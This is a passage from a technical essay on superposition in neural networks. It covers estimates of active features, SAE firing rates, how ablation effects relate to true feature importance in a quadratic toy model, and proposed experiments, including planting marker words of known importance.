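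On artificial data, counting the nonzero strengths overestimated the number of active features. Deng and colleagues therefore also tried dividing the sum of the strengths by the largest one. If the strengths are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the result is 8/4 = 2 active features rather than 4. The version they relied on most adds a penalty for any part of the activation that the directions don't explain. On artificial data, both versions gave estimates close to the true number when those estimates were below 20, but they leveled off when more features were active.

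They applied this to several small language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. The vectors representing tokens were much sparser than random data. The number of active features grew with the size of the vectors, but more slowly. In BERT, activations were sparsest in the first and last layers.

These estimates give the average number of features active at once, while the toy models require a firing rate for each feature. The average firing rate also depends on the total number of features, which the researcher chooses. If ten features are active at once, the average rate is 1% with 1,000 features in total and 0.1% with 10,000.

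#### Firing rates from SAEs

An SAE gives a firing rate for each feature, but the average rate depends on how researchers train the SAE. Braun and colleagues' local SAE for GPT-2 had 69 active features per token out of about 26,000 live ones, an average firing rate of 0.27%. Their end-to-end SAE raised the loss by the same amount with 28 active features out of 22,000, or 0.13%. With a TopK SAE, the researcher sets the number of active features directly.

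A twofold difference has little effect on the theory's predictions for important features, but it affects which features a network should ignore. In the quadratic model, if the average rate is 0.27%, the network ignores features whose importance is below about 0.3% of the threshold for getting their own dimension. At a rate of 0.13%, this cutoff is about 0.14%.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features in a way that combines firing rate and strength. They add up each SAE feature's strengths over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives the feature's share s_i. The effective number of features is then

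F = exp(−Σ_i s_i ln s_i)

Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the four count as about 2.6. On toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known degree of superposition.

Bereska and colleagues argue that a feature's share reflects its importance, because the sparsity penalty allows a feature to be strong only if this improves the SAE's approximation. But a feature with a strength of 10 on 1% of tokens has the same share as one with a strength of 1 on 10% of tokens. The share is therefore a reasonable basis for counting features, but it cannot separate importance from frequency. It also reflects importance for rebuilding the activations rather than for predicting text.

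Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by using frequency in place of importance. Their toy loss has no weights, so a feature that the network ignores adds 4/3 of its firing rate to the loss. When they apply the theory to language models, the features are tokens, and counting token frequencies doesn't require an SAE. But their model, like that of Guo and colleagues, cannot include a feature that is rare but very important to get right.

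#### The defender's reply

This premise is the easiest to defend. The per-occurrence ablation effect already removes the firing rate. It still includes the feature's strength, but that may be harmless, because changing the unit of strength changes the importance weight without changing the problem the network has to solve. If the network has separate weights for writing and reading a feature, the theory depends only on the product of the importance weight and the mean square strength, which is what the per-occurrence effect measures in the simplest case. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the SAE's firing rates.

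### What the task determines and what the network learned

Unlike the importance weight, which is a property of the task, the ablation effect is a property of one trained network. The quadratic model shows exactly how the two differ.

Suppose we multiply the squared length n_i of one feature's column by a factor u, keeping its direction the same. The feature's term in the first part of the loss becomes (k − 1)(u n_i − v_i)², and its interference with other features is multiplied by u. The loss is therefore a quadratic function of u in which the coefficient of u² is (k − 1)n_i². In a trained network, the minimum is at u = 1. At u = 0, where the feature is gone, the loss is higher by

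(k − 1)n_i²

This again assumes that the bias adjusts to the removal. The formula for the ablation effect contains n_i, the coefficient the network learned for the feature, but not the true importance v_i. n_i equals v_i only if the feature has its own dimension.

Dividing the ablation effect by k − 1 and taking the square root therefore gives n_i as an estimate of the importance. The table shows n_i for the four features with a firing rate of 5%, in networks of three widths.

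| Feature's true importance | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, one dimension | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Estimate, two dimensions | 1 | 0.29 | 0.083 | 0.008 |
| Estimate, three dimensions | 1 | 0.30 | 0.099 | 0.024 |

The estimates rank the features correctly at every width, but in a narrow network they greatly understate the importance of the less important features. In the one-dimensional network, the estimate for the third feature is less than a third of the true value. The estimates improve as the network gets wider and would be exact with four dimensions. A defender can therefore propose measuring ablation effects in the widest network available.

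Real networks may not follow this pattern. Shi and colleagues cite a study of the Pythia models in which removing a single neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. All Pythia models learn from essentially the same text, so recognizing French is very unlikely to be 40 times less important in the larger model. The larger model probably recognizes French in several ways, so each neuron that detects it matters less. The study removed neurons, not features, but it suggests that greater width can also make ablation effects smaller by adding redundancy, which the quadratic model leaves out.

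Refitting the network without a feature comes closest to measuring the feature's importance for the task, but an internal feature is hard to withhold from a language model because the model can recompute it from the text.

### A test of the theory's predictions

Even if none of the premises is exactly true, a measured importance would be useful if it made the theory's predictions come out right. A convincing test would have these steps:

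1. Choose a layer and a list of features that do not depend on a single SAE training run.
2. Measure each feature's firing rate and typical strength on a large body of text.
3. Estimate each feature's importance in a different network, preferably a wider one.
4. Use the toy theory to predict how much capacity each feature gets and which features share dimensions.
5. Calculate the actual capacities and overlaps from the features' directions and lengths, and compare them with the predictions.

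Using a different network in step 3 is essential. In the quadratic model, all features that share dimensions have n_i = t C_i, where n_i is the importance estimated by ablation, C_i is the capacity, and t is the threshold from the capacity formula. Comparing estimated importance with capacity across these features in one network would therefore give a perfect correlation whatever the true importances are. *Spectral Superposition* derives a similar relation for the model of Elhage and colleagues. If the network uses all of its capacity, then within a group of features that share a subspace, each feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its column.

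The predictions should also be more accurate than those based on firing rates alone. In Guo and colleagues' toy networks, frequent features got more capacity even though all features were equally important, so frequency alone could produce a correlation between estimated importance and capacity. Comparing features with similar firing rates would control for this.

The size of an SAE's dictionary also limits the average capacity of its features. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so 46,080 SAE features in 768 dimensions have an average capacity of at most 0.017. Doubling the dictionary size would halve this limit without changing the language model. The test should therefore compare the features' relative capacities, using the same list of features throughout.

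#### Partial tests

No published study appears to have run this test on a trained language model. Shi and colleagues found no study that had measured even a simpler quantity, which they call the packing degree, in a trained network. The packing degree is the number of overlapping features per dimension that a given kind of readout can recover to a chosen accuracy. For the two features that share one dimension in opposite directions, it is 2 with a ReLU readout if the features are rare enough, and 0 with a linear readout if the required accuracy is high.

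*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) comes closest. In its autoencoder, trained on real text, a word's frequency predicted how the network stored it. With 800 hidden dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, meaning that a linear readout could recover them well enough despite their overlaps. Another 4,073 words were in nonlinear superposition, which requires a readout with a nonlinearity such as a ReLU.

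Related words can also help a network recover each other, so frequency was not the only influence. As the researchers made the network wider, the vectors for month names became perpendicular, while those for Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. The capacity formula would miss such differences because it assumes that features are independent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* compares words by frequency and correlation, not importance, so it does not test the part of the theory that depends on importance weights.

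The scaling results of Liu and colleagues can't replace the test, because the theory could predict the total loss correctly and still be wrong about which features get more capacity.

#### Planting features of known importance

Researchers could build importance into the training text instead of estimating it. Multiplying the loss on French passages by ten would not be enough, because it would affect training much like including ten times as much French text. It would change how often features effectively fire as well as how much they matter.

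A better method would be to insert invented marker words into the text, all equally often. Each marker would help predict which of two other invented words appears several tokens later. One marker might always be followed by the same word, while another is followed by one of the two words 60% of the time. Without the marker, both words are equally likely, so the average loss on that word is at least 0.693 nats. The first marker lowers this minimum to zero, and the second lowers it by 0.020 nats, to 0.673.

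The researcher would then know every marker's firing rate and its benefit in nats without removing anything from the network. If the theory is right, the reliable marker should get more capacity in a network with too little room, and markers with intermediate reliability should fall in between. The researcher would need several training runs to average out chance differences, and each run would have to be long enough for the network to learn the fainter signal from the weaker markers. The experiment could use small language models, so it would take much less compute than measuring the importance of every feature in a large one.
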